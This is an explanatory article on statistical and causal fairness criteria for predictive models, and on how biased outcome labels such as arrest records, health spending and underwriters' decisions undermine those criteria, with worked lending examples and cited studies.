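# Counterfactual and statistical fairness criteria when outcome labels are biased

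## Background: labels, statistical fairness criteria and causal models

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictions about people treat social groups justly, and of how to measure or enforce that. Many of its criteria are either statistical or causal. Statistical criteria compare rates across groups, such as a predictor's error rates for men and women. Causal criteria concern what would have happened if, for example, a person's race or the decision they received had been different. In both cases, the predictor has usually been trained on recorded outcomes, which can reflect discrimination by the people and institutions that produced them.

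### A lender and its records

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The office alleged that Earnest had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and had failed to test them for disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group regardless of intent. The central complaint, as summarised in ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), was that the models disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest did not admit any of the allegations, according to the office's settlement document.

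We can introduce the notation with a simplified example of a lender in a similar position. The lender has records of old applications, each of which a human underwriter approved or refused, and wants a model to decide new ones.

- A is the protected attribute, such as race. With two groups, A is 0 or 1.
- X stands for the other features in the file: income, debts, credit history.
- Y is the recorded label. Here Y = 1 if the underwriter approved the application.
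- Y* is the outcome of interest, which is whether the applicant would repay the loan.
- Ŷ is the prediction that the model computes from X and sometimes from A.

The lender fits Ŷ to Y because the file contains Y. If underwriters turned away people who would have repaid, Y and Y* differ. If they did so more often in one group, the label's bias depends on A, which is called label bias.

Y does not always mean the same thing in different papers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses it for the "true outcome", for example whether a borrower defaults. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses it for an outcome that historical bias may have contaminated. It is useful to check which meaning a paper uses when reading its results about error rates.

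### Rates and criteria from a table of counts

Suppose the lender tries its model on 200 old applications, 100 from each group. The numbers are invented.

| Group and label | Ŷ = 1 | Ŷ = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, Y = 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A = 0, Y = 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A = 1, Y = 1 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| A = 1, Y = 0 | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with Y = 1 who get Ŷ = 1. It is 80% in both groups (40/50 in group 0 and 16/20 in group 1). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with Y = 0 who get Ŷ = 1. It is 20% in both groups (10/50 and 16/80). The false negative rate is 1 minus the TPR. All three rates are calculated from Ŷ and Y, without using Y*. The base rate is the share of a group with Y = 1, which is 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with Ŷ = 1 who have Y = 1. It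 is 80% (40/50) in group 0 and 50% (16/32) in group 1.

A positive prediction favours the applicant in lending but usually counts against the person in criminal justice, where Y = 1 means a new offence or arrest. A false positive there is someone classified as high-risk who has no new offence or arrest.

The four statistical criteria that matter most can all be written with these symbols.

**Demographic parity** requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

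P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Statistical parity requires that membership in a protected group have no correlation with the decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions across groups. The lender's model fails this criterion because it makes positive predictions for 50% of group 0 and 32% of group 1.

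**Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity with loan repayment in mind as the label. Under this criterion, people who pay back their loans should have had the same chance of getting one, regardless of their group.

**Equalized odds** adds the same demand for false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

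Equivalently, Ŷ and A are independent given Y. Hardt and colleagues justify the criterion on the grounds that it penalizes models that are accurate only for the majority. A perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, always satisfies it, and so does the lender's model, although that model is far from perfect.

**Calibration** applies to a score S, such as an estimated probability that Y = 1, and requires that a given score go with the same frequency of Y = 1 in each group:

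P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every value s

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which this frequency must also equal s, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have Y = 1. They argue that if 0.3 corresponds to a different frequency in each group, whoever uses the score has a reason to treat people with identical scores differently by group. When the score is Ŷ itself, calibration implies equal PPVs, a condition called predictive parity. The lender's model violates predictive parity because its PPVs are 80% and 50%.

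The eight counts in the table are enough to check the criteria for any binary predictor, whatever its features or internal workings. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call them "observational". They are also called "statistical".

It is no accident that the lender's model satisfies equalized odds and fails calibration. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no useful predictor can satisfy both. The arithmetic for the binary case is in an identity that Chouldechova derived, where p is a group's base rate:

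FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the lender requires a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 80% in both groups. In the group with p = 0.5, the identity gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In the group with p = 0.2, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The gap in false positive rates follows from the base rates, so retraining cannot close it while PPV and TPR stay fixed.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the general version for scores. A score can be calibrated within groups and have equal averages across groups, both among the positives and among the negatives, only if the base rates are equal or the features determine the label perfectly. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires the data to be close to one of those special cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

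The best-known real example is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct, which Chouldechova's identity allows because the recorded reoffending rates differed: 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Florida data that both sides used.

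### Causal graphs and structural equations

As Kilbertus and colleagues point out, several causal structures can usually generate the same joint distribution, so a table of counts does not determine how the counts came about. Causal criteria therefore also need a model of which variables influence which others.

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The arrows may not form a loop. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives it as a function of its direct causes (its "parents") and of background factors U that the model leaves unexplained. Each equation is an assignment, so the right side sets the value of the left side and not the reverse. The values of the background factors determine the values of all the other variables.

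For a worked example it helps to have a protected attribute with a cause of its own, so let A now be religion. Let Z be the region an applicant comes from, with Z = 1 for rural, and let X be income in thousands of dollars a year. Region affects religion, because communities of faith cluster geographically. It also affects income. Religion affects income as well, say because employers pay members of group 1 less. The predictor uses income only. The arrows are Z → A, Z → X, A → X and X → Ŷ, and the equations for the last two variables are:

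X = 60 − 10A − 20Z + U

Ŷ = 1 if X is at least 45, and 0 otherwise

Half of all applicants are rural. Group 1 makes up 80% of the rural applicants and 20% of the others. U is everything else that affects income, and it takes the values −16, −8, 0, 8 and 16 with equal probability, independently of region and religion.

One way to measure the income gap between the groups is to observe A. In group 1, 80% of people are rural, so the average income is 60 − 10 − 16 = 34. In group 0, 20% are rural, so the average is 60 − 4 = 56. The observed gap is 22.

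Setting A gives a different answer. To set A = 1, one replaces the equation for A with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. This intervention, written do(A = 1), removes the arrow from Z to A in the graph. Changing people's religion does not move them, so half the population is still rural, and average income becomes 60 − 10 − 10 = 40. Under do(A = 0) it is 50. Religion therefore accounts for 10 of the observed gap of 22, and the other 12 comes from region, a common cause of religion and income. A lender with no record of region would see only the gap of 22 and could not separate the two parts, a problem called unmeasured confounding.

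If A has no causes in common with the other variables, averages are the same whether we observe A's value or set it. Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to normally meet this condition.

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the same distinction in ordinary language with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Almost everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because it adds a supposition to what we already know, including that Kennedy died. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because we have to imagine events happening differently, and Kennedy might then have survived.

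### Computing a counterfactual

An intervention on a whole population gives averages, whereas a counterfactual concerns a particular person about whom we already know something. For example, suppose a rural applicant from group 1 has an income of 38 and the threshold is 45, so Ŷ = 0. The counterfactual is what the prediction would have been had this applicant belonged to group 0. Pearl's method computes this in three steps.

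1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the evidence. For this applicant 38 = 60 − 10 − 20 + U, so U = 8. The applicant earns 8 more than is typical for the region and religion.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 0. Region keeps its value, since religion does not affect it in this model.
3. Prediction: recompute what lies downstream of A, with the inferred U. Income becomes 60 − 0 − 20 + 8 = 48, which is above the threshold, so Ŷ = 1.

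The example therefore gives three different incomes for group 0. People actually in group 0 earn 56 on average, the whole population would average 50 if everyone were in group 0, and this applicant would earn 48 if they were in group 0. We need the last figure to answer the question about the applicant, and calculating it required the inference about U.

Income changes along with religion. Editing the religion field in the application form and leaving income at 38 would not change the prediction, because the predictor does not use A.

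The evidence often leaves U uncertain, so the answer is a probability. Suppose we know only that the applicant is rural, belongs to group 1 and got Ŷ = 0. Their income is 30 + U, which is below 45 for every value of U except 16. Abduction therefore leaves −16, −8, 0 and 8 as possible values of U, each with probability 1/4. If the applicant had belonged to group 0, their income would have been 24, 32, 40 or 48, and only 48 reaches the threshold. The probability of a positive prediction is therefore 25% in the counterfactual case and 0% in the actual one. Counterfactual fairness, proposed by Kusner and colleagues, requires such distributions to match.

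These results all depend on the equation. If the coefficient on A were −5 instead of −10, the same applicant would have U = 3 and a counterfactual income of 43, and Ŷ would stay at 0. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the functions, which the calculation requires, is a strong assumption.

### Two questions called counterfactual

The example so far has varied the applicant's attribute. In a different literature, "counterfactual" refers to varying the decision, as in asking whether this applicant would have repaid if the lender had granted the loan.

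D denotes the decision, with D = 1 if the lender grants the loan. D is distinct from the prediction Ŷ because a human may see the prediction and decide otherwise. The potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), are the outcomes a person would have under each decision, and the data contain only the one that matches the decision taken. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses college admissions as its example. Y(1) is whether an applicant would earn a degree if the college admitted them, and Y(0) is whether they would earn one if it did not, as they easily could at another college.

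Causal fairness criteria differ in whether they vary the decision or the protected attribute. A criterion that varies the decision might require that, among applicants who would graduate if admitted, a college admit the same proportion from each race. One that varies the attribute might require that the admission decision not depend on the effect of race on test scores through schooling. Despite their similar names, counterfactual equalized odds varies the decision and counterfactual fairness varies the attribute.

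Answering the attribute question means replacing the equation for A, which can change everything downstream of A. The rural applicant's income goes from 38 to 48. Answering the decision question means replacing the equation for D. The applicant's religion and income of 38 stay the same, and the unknown is whether they would have kept up the payments.

The baseline decision depends on the setting. A lender cares about Y(1), repayment if it lends, which is what Y* meant for the lender at the start. For tools that flag people for help or scrutiny, the relevant outcome is more often Y(0), what happens if nobody steps in. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. A student who passed with a tutor's help has a pass on record but might have failed without one. The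 district needs to predict whether students would fail without a tutor.

The two questions also differ in whether a randomized experiment could answer them. A lender could, at some cost, estimate the average of Y(1) among applicants it would normally refuse by granting loans to a random sample of them and seeing how many repay. No such experiment is possible for the effect of race or sex, because nobody can assign them at random.

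## How recorded outcomes come to carry discrimination

A recorded label Y can depart from the outcome of interest Y* in four main ways. The record may measure the outcome badly. The developer may have chosen a different quantity that was easier to obtain. A person's judgement may stand in for the outcome. The outcome may be missing for everyone who did not get a certain decision. The protected attribute affects the label through a different path in each case, so the remedies differ. In a fifth, separate case, the label is accurate but the outcome itself results from past injustice.

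### Arrests in place of offences

Tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend learn from arrests, because nobody has a complete record of offences. In the causal graph, offending leads to arrest (Y* → Y). Bias enters if race also affects arrest, either directly (A → Y) or through where police patrol (A → neighbourhood → Y). Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call the result "target variable bias". Assuming that police never arrest the innocent, they write

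P(Y = 1 | X, A) = (1 − γ(X, A)) × P(Y* = 1 | X, A)

where γ is the share of offenders who escape arrest. The label is biased if γ differs between groups.

The evidence for such a difference is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Mitchell and Caudy's *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (2015) used data on individuals from a US survey that began in 1997 with 8,984 people aged 12 to 16 and regularly asked them about their own offences and arrests. About 60% reported at least one drug offence and about 8% a drug arrest, according to the data archive ICPSR's *Race and Drug Arrests*, so arrests miss most offenders of any race. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Ojmarrh Mitchell*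 reports that black respondents had 83% greater odds of a drug arrest than white respondents by age 22, and 235% greater odds by 27. Drug offending, other offending and living in the kind of neighbourhood that police target for drugs did not explain the gap, which suggests that race affects arrests in some way other than through neighbourhood. *Epidemiology of drug arrests in the United States* (Rouhani, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also found, using a different survey for 2015 to 2019, that black respondents reported the least drug use and selling but had higher odds of arrest.

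Part of the racial gap in drug arrests may depend on what counts as an offence. According to *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, black respondents made up 13% of people who had used cannabis in the past year and 23% of those users' drug arrests, but they also made 24% of purchases, so their arrest rate per purchase was about average. An older US government report, *Racial Disparity in U.S. Drug Arrests* (1995), attributed 10 points of a 23-point disparity to race-neutral factors and could not explain the other 13. It recommended checking whether offenders' denial of drug use in surveys could account for the rest.

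The bias also changes over time. Pew Charitable Trusts found that racial disparities in drug arrests narrowed between 2009 and 2019, largely because methamphetamine arrests, mostly of white people, rose quickly while marijuana arrests fell. A correction based on 2009 surveys would have been too large in 2019.

For some violent crimes, arrest records can understate black offending relative to white offending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders. Most of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with larger shares of black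 offenders. When the researchers used regression to isolate the role of race, the sign of its coefficient depended on which crimes they included. Adjusting assault labels on the assumption that arrests always overstate black offending could therefore shift them in the wrong direction.

Mismeasurement also affects which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably offended less, because each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person is also less likely to offend in future. A model trained on arrests still gives them the higher risk score, because they are more likely to be caught. Zanger-Tishler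 and colleagues prove that, for a model linear in a feature, dropping the feature improves predictions of the true outcome Y* if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with Y* and the recorded outcome Y have opposite signs.

### Health spending in place of health need

Sometimes the label accurately measures the wrong thing. The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical costs. In the graph, need affects spending (Y* → Y), and race affects spending through access to care (A → access → Y).

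In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's costs and health in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

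The algorithm looked fair when judged against its label, because black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But the black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score. Their costs were still similar because black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons for this gap, including barriers that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

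Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. These replacements raised the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes each model's top 3% of patients.

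| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of black patients but changed predictive performance much less. Doctors, who could also enrol patients with lower scores, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment at each score had not depended on race.

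The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later worked with a synthetic version of the data, which the original researchers had released. They kept cost as the label but removed past spending and demographics from the inputs, leaving only current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients with high needs and more black patients than the full model did. At least in this case, a developer who had to keep a bad label could still reduce the harm by removing some inputs.

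Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable. In their case, the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results to use in place of costs. Those records are also imperfect, because a patient with poor access to care may have conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. If undiagnosed conditions are more common among black patients, the study understates the gap in health.

### Human judgement as the label

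A developer may also train a model on what somebody decided or thought about each person. For a supervisor's rating of an employee, the graph has arrows from performance to rating (Y* → Y) and, if the supervisor is prejudiced, from the protected attribute to the rating (A → Y). An underwriter decides before any repayment and sees only the application, so the arrows into Y come from X and perhaps A, with none from Y*. A model trained on these decisions learns to imitate the underwriter's predictions. Earnest, for example, allegedly trained its models on discretionary human decisions, and Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring algorithms that predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings.

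*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) expresses assumptions about how labels become biased as small programs. In one example, loan officers reject 10% of applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay, and no such applicants from elsewhere. An applicant who could repay therefore has a 90% chance of a positive label if they come from the poor neighbourhood, and a 100% chance if they don't. Training on the decisions of many officers averages out their individual quirks but preserves any prejudice they share.

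Labels can also be biased for reasons other than prejudice. In medical imaging, for example, models learn from outlines that annotators draw around tumours or skin lesions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that annotators often draw these outlines too tightly or too loosely when contrast is low, as it can be for some skin tones.

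### Selective labels

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Likewise, a court sees whether a defendant commits a new offence while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them. In this problem, called selective labels, the decision D determines whose outcome enters the data. The protected attribute may affect the decision (A → D). Things the decision maker noticed but did not record may affect both the decision (U → D) and the outcome (U → Y*).

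Recorded outcomes can carry discrimination even when every recorded label is correct. In an invented example, each group has 100 loan applicants, 70 of whom would repay, but underwriters hold group 1 to a stricter standard.

| | Approved | Approved and repaid | Refused | Refused but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80 | 64 | 20 | 6 |
| Group 1 | 40 | 38 | 60 | 32 |

Among borrowers, the repayment rate is 80% in group 0 and 95% in group 1, so group 1, which faced discrimination, looks like the better risk. If the lender instead counts every refusal as a failure to repay, the rates are 64% and 38%, and group 1 looks much worse. The true rate is 70% in both groups. Potential-outcome methods try to estimate this rate using assumptions about how the underwriters decided.

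Selection can also happen before any official makes a decision. The FBI data on violent crime contain only incidents that police knew about, and whether police know about an incident often depends on whether somebody reported it. Fogliato and colleagues therefore treat the arrest rates in these data as probable upper bounds on the rates for all crimes, and argue that the bias cannot be corrected with these data alone.

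### Accurate labels of unjust outcomes

Suppose a lender has perfect records of repayment, including for a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Y then equals Y* for everyone in the file, which rules out all the problems above, but discrimination can still affect the label. Kusner and Loftus (*Nature*, 2020) give the example of people with disabilities, who find it harder to repay loans because employers are less likely to hire them. The causal path is A → hiring → income → Y*, so the effect of hiring discrimination is also present in Y.

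Better measurement cannot help here because repayment was recorded correctly. It might seem fairer to use whether the applicant would have repaid if employers had not discriminated. No survey or audit can measure this, because the discrimination did happen. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model to estimate an "unbiased version of loan repayment".

Researchers disagree about whether to call this label bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues define label bias as systematic measurement error, which excludes it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, begin their account of label bias by observing that labels reflect "undesirable disparities in society", which seems to include it. Adriaensen and colleagues treat historical bias as a separate category.

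People who agree on every fact about the applicants could still disagree about whether Y* should be repayment as it will happen or as it would have happened under fair treatment. One view is that the lender's forecast is correct and the employers are to blame. Lending to people who will default costs the lender money and leaves the borrowers in debt, whatever caused the default. The opposing view is that a person who lost a job to discrimination now loses a loan because of it, and the lender's accurate forecast passes the harm on. If Y* is defined as repayment under fair treatment, Y again differs from Y*, but nobody can observe the difference even in principle.

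In the health-spending case, whether the label was biased depends largely on the decision maker's purpose. Insurance claims accurately recorded spending, which unequal access to care had helped to shape. Spending was a biased label because the programme was meant to serve patients with the greatest needs. If the programme's only purpose had been to save money, future cost would have been much closer to the outcome of interest, and any objection would have been about the injustice behind the costs. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that saving money was part of the goal.

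### Why the data do not reveal the gap

Measuring label bias directly requires data on the true outcome Y* as well as the recorded outcome Y. Without Y*, different true rates can explain the same records. Suppose police arrest 12% of group 0 and 24% of group 1. It may be that 24% of group 0 and 48% of group 1 commit offences and police catch half the offenders in each group, in which case the label preserves the true ratio between the groups. But it could also be that 48% of both groups commit offences and police catch a quarter of the offenders in group 0 and half of those in group 1, in which case the label creates a difference where there is none. More records would make the estimates of the two arrest rates more precise, but would not show which explanation is correct.

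Testing the model on new data does not reveal the bias if the new labels share it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the health-cost algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is reliable and well measured.

Some recent methods look for label errors within the data. Parikh and colleagues train a model on the annotators' outlines and count, for each group, the places where its confident predictions differ from those outlines. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, 2026) estimate how strongly each training example affects the model's predictions, since wrong labels tend to have unusual influence. They flipped 20% of the labels in one class of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and detected nearly 90% of the errors. Mislabelled chest X-rays also had consistently higher influence scores.

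These methods work best when most labels are correct and the errors stand out. If every underwriter applies the same stricter standard to one group, a model trained on their decisions will probably learn that standard, and its predictions will match the biased labels. Parikh and colleagues caution that their estimates may reflect errors in the model, and that without verified outlines they cannot attribute differences between skin tones to the labels alone. Their correction also requires knowing which group has more accurate labels. They tried choosing the group on which the model had lower error early in training, but that group may just have easier images.

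Ceccon and colleagues propose measures of data bias that need no outside information. In their experiments, they flipped positive labels to negative for disadvantaged groups in the training data and kept the original labels for testing. Label bias did more harm than having few examples of a group, especially when combined with features that reveal group membership. These results are good evidence about the effects of the added bias, but they cannot show how biased the original labels were. In COMPAS, one of the datasets they used, the original labels are records of arrest.

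### Estimating the gap with outside information

A second measure of the same outcome can fill in part of the missing column. The drug surveys do this for offending, although people may misreport their own behaviour at rates that differ between groups. Measurements that do not rely on anyone's account avoid that problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a study that estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for those estimates.

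If the data already include an alternative label, a small sample may be enough to compare it with the original. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applied a tool called AEquity to 1,024 patients, 3% of those available in the health-spending data, and reports that this was enough to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as the label. The tool could identify the less biased label only because that label was already among the options.

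A third possibility is to obtain correct labels for a random subsample. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains the method for labels assigned by a language model, but it applies to other labels too. The original labels give a precise but biased estimate for the full sample, and a hand-checked audit of the subsample measures the bias so that it can be subtracted. Suppose a hospital's records show a disease in 30% of 10,000 patients from group 1. Doctors examine a random 200 of them and find 16 cases that the records missed and no false ones. The recorded rate is therefore about 8 percentage points too low, and the corrected rate is 38%, with a margin of error of about 4 points, almost all of it due to the size of the audit. Group 0 needs its own audit because the error may differ between groups.

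Small audits have limited power to detect such differences. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) addresses this in medicine, where expert labels are slow and expensive to obtain, by combining a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones to estimate a model's performance in each group more precisely. Adriaensen and colleagues use a small subset with both biased and unbiased labels to estimate how often truly positive and truly negative cases get the wrong label in each of two groups. They then use these error rates to train a model on the remaining data. They advise against learning the error rates and the model together from biased labels alone, because there is then no unique best solution.

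All of this requires finding out the truth for at least some people. A doctor can re-examine a patient and a lender can make some loans at random, but nobody can check for offences that left no trace. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the share of hidden reoffenders as unknown and calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a finding about fairness.

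## What equalized odds can and cannot detect in biased labels

Equalized odds compares the prediction Ŷ with the recorded label Y, so its result depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 400 in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay (Y* = 1). The records for group 0 are correct, but underwriters recorded half of the qualified applicants in group 1 as unqualified. Group 1 therefore has 200 applicants with Y = 1 and 800 with Y = 0, and 200 of those 800 would repay.

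The lender is choosing between two models. The copying model reproduces the records exactly (Ŷ = Y). The wider model selects everyone who would repay (Ŷ = Y*), 400 people in each group. In the table, the recorded rates use Y and the true rates use Y*.

| Model and group | Selected, of those with Y = 1 | Selected, of those with Y = 0 | Recorded TPR | Recorded FPR | True TPR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
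| Copying, group 0 | 400 of 400 | 0 of 600 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Copying, group 1 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Wider, group 0 | 400 of 400 | 0 of 600 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Wider, group 1 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

The copying model satisfies equalized odds, although it finds only half of the qualified people in group 1. The wider model makes no mistakes but fails, because its false positive rate against the recorded labels is 25% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. Its 200 "false positives" are exactly the qualified people the underwriters misjudged. An auditor who relied on equalized odds alone would recommend the copying model.

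A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but "perfect" means only that it matches the recorded labels. If those labels contain underwriters' mistakes, a model that reproduces every label, mistakes included, still satisfies the criterion.

Equal opportunity doesn't distinguish the two models in this example, since both have a recorded TPR of 100% in both groups. Demographic parity does, because the copying model selects 40% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. But the copying model would also violate demographic parity if group 1 really did have half as many people who would repay.

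A real model can come close to copying the errors only if its features reveal where they are. This can easily happen. Suppose the 200 misrecorded applicants all live in one district, where underwriters refused everybody. A model trained on the file will learn to refuse everybody there too. Those refusals won't lower its recorded TPR, because the TPR counts only applicants with Y = 1, and the district has none.

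### How random errors distort the measured rates

In the opposite case, the label errors are unrelated to the features. Let q be the share of a group that is truly positive, and suppose that a fraction f of these people, chosen at random, are recorded as Y = 0. Nobody who is truly negative is recorded as Y = 1. Let TPR* and FPR* be the model's true positive and false positive rates in the group, measured against the true outcomes.

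The recorded negatives are a mixture of two kinds of people. There are the true negatives, who make up 1 − q of the group, and the misrecorded positives, who make up fq. The model selects a fraction FPR* of the true negatives and a fraction TPR* of the misrecorded positives. Dividing the number selected by the total gives the recorded false positive rate:

FPR = [(1 − q) × FPR* + fq × TPR*] / [(1 − q) + fq]

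If ρ stands for the share of recorded negatives who are truly positive, which is fq / (1 − q + fq), this becomes

FPR = (1 − ρ) × FPR* + ρ × TPR*

The recorded TPR equals the true one because the people who still have Y = 1 are a random sample of the true positives. Fogliato and colleagues derive the same relations in the supplement to their 2020 paper. They also show that the recorded PPV is the true PPV multiplied by 1 − f.

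In group 1, q is 0.4 and f is 0.5, so ρ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The wider model's recorded FPR is therefore 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1, or 25%, as shown in the table.

The formula also applies to imperfect models. Suppose a model selects 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default, in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds with respect to the true outcomes. On the records, its FPR is 10% in group 0 and 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 80% = 27.5% in group 1, so it appears to be nearly three times as lenient towards unqualified people in group 1. If the lender improves the model by raising the true TPR to 95% in both groups without changing the true FPR, the model looks worse, because the recorded FPR in group 1 rises to about 31%.

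If the errors go the other way, so that some unqualified people have Y = 1, the recorded FPR is correct and the recorded TPR is too low. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) examines decision rules that satisfy a fairness constraint on mislabelled data. It likewise identifies a type of labelling error under which constraints on false positive rates are robust and constraints on true positive rates generally are not. An auditor who knows the direction of the errors, and has good reason to think they are random within each group, can therefore trust one of the two rates.

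The copying model does not fit this formula, because its predictions depend on which people the underwriters misrecorded. A theorem by Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, does fit it. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the records, they show, then

gap in true TPR = |recorded TPR − recorded FPR| × |difference in f between the groups|

For the copying model this is 1 × 0.5, the gap between 100% and 50%. A similar equation holds for false positive rates. According to the theorem, a model that passes the test on biased records fails it on the true outcomes, unless the model is useless or the error rates are the same in both groups.

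The proof assumes that, among people with the same record and group, the prediction is unrelated to the truth, which limits how widely the theorem applies. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the model is trained only on recorded labels. But the model also uses features such as income, which can distinguish someone who would repay but was misrecorded from someone who would default. Their paper also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the features. Under that assumption, the mixture formula above applies to any useful model that uses only the features, and the theorem does not. The theorem works best for models that have learned the pattern of the errors, as in the district example.

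The hidden gap can also favor the group with incorrect labels. In a small example by Wang and colleagues, one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong, with errors in both directions. A classifier with a recorded TPR of 50% in both groups has a true TPR of 50% in the group with correct labels and 67% in the other.

### Two worlds with the same file

So far we have known which of the 2,000 applicants would repay, but the lender has only the file. The file is also consistent with a case where only 200 people in group 1 would repay and the underwriters recorded everyone correctly.

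In this second world, the copying model makes no errors. The wider model lends to 200 people in group 1 who will default, so its measured false positive rate of 25% is correct. Equalized odds now gives the right answer about both models. Yet the first four columns of numbers in the table are the same as before, and only the two columns of true rates have changed.

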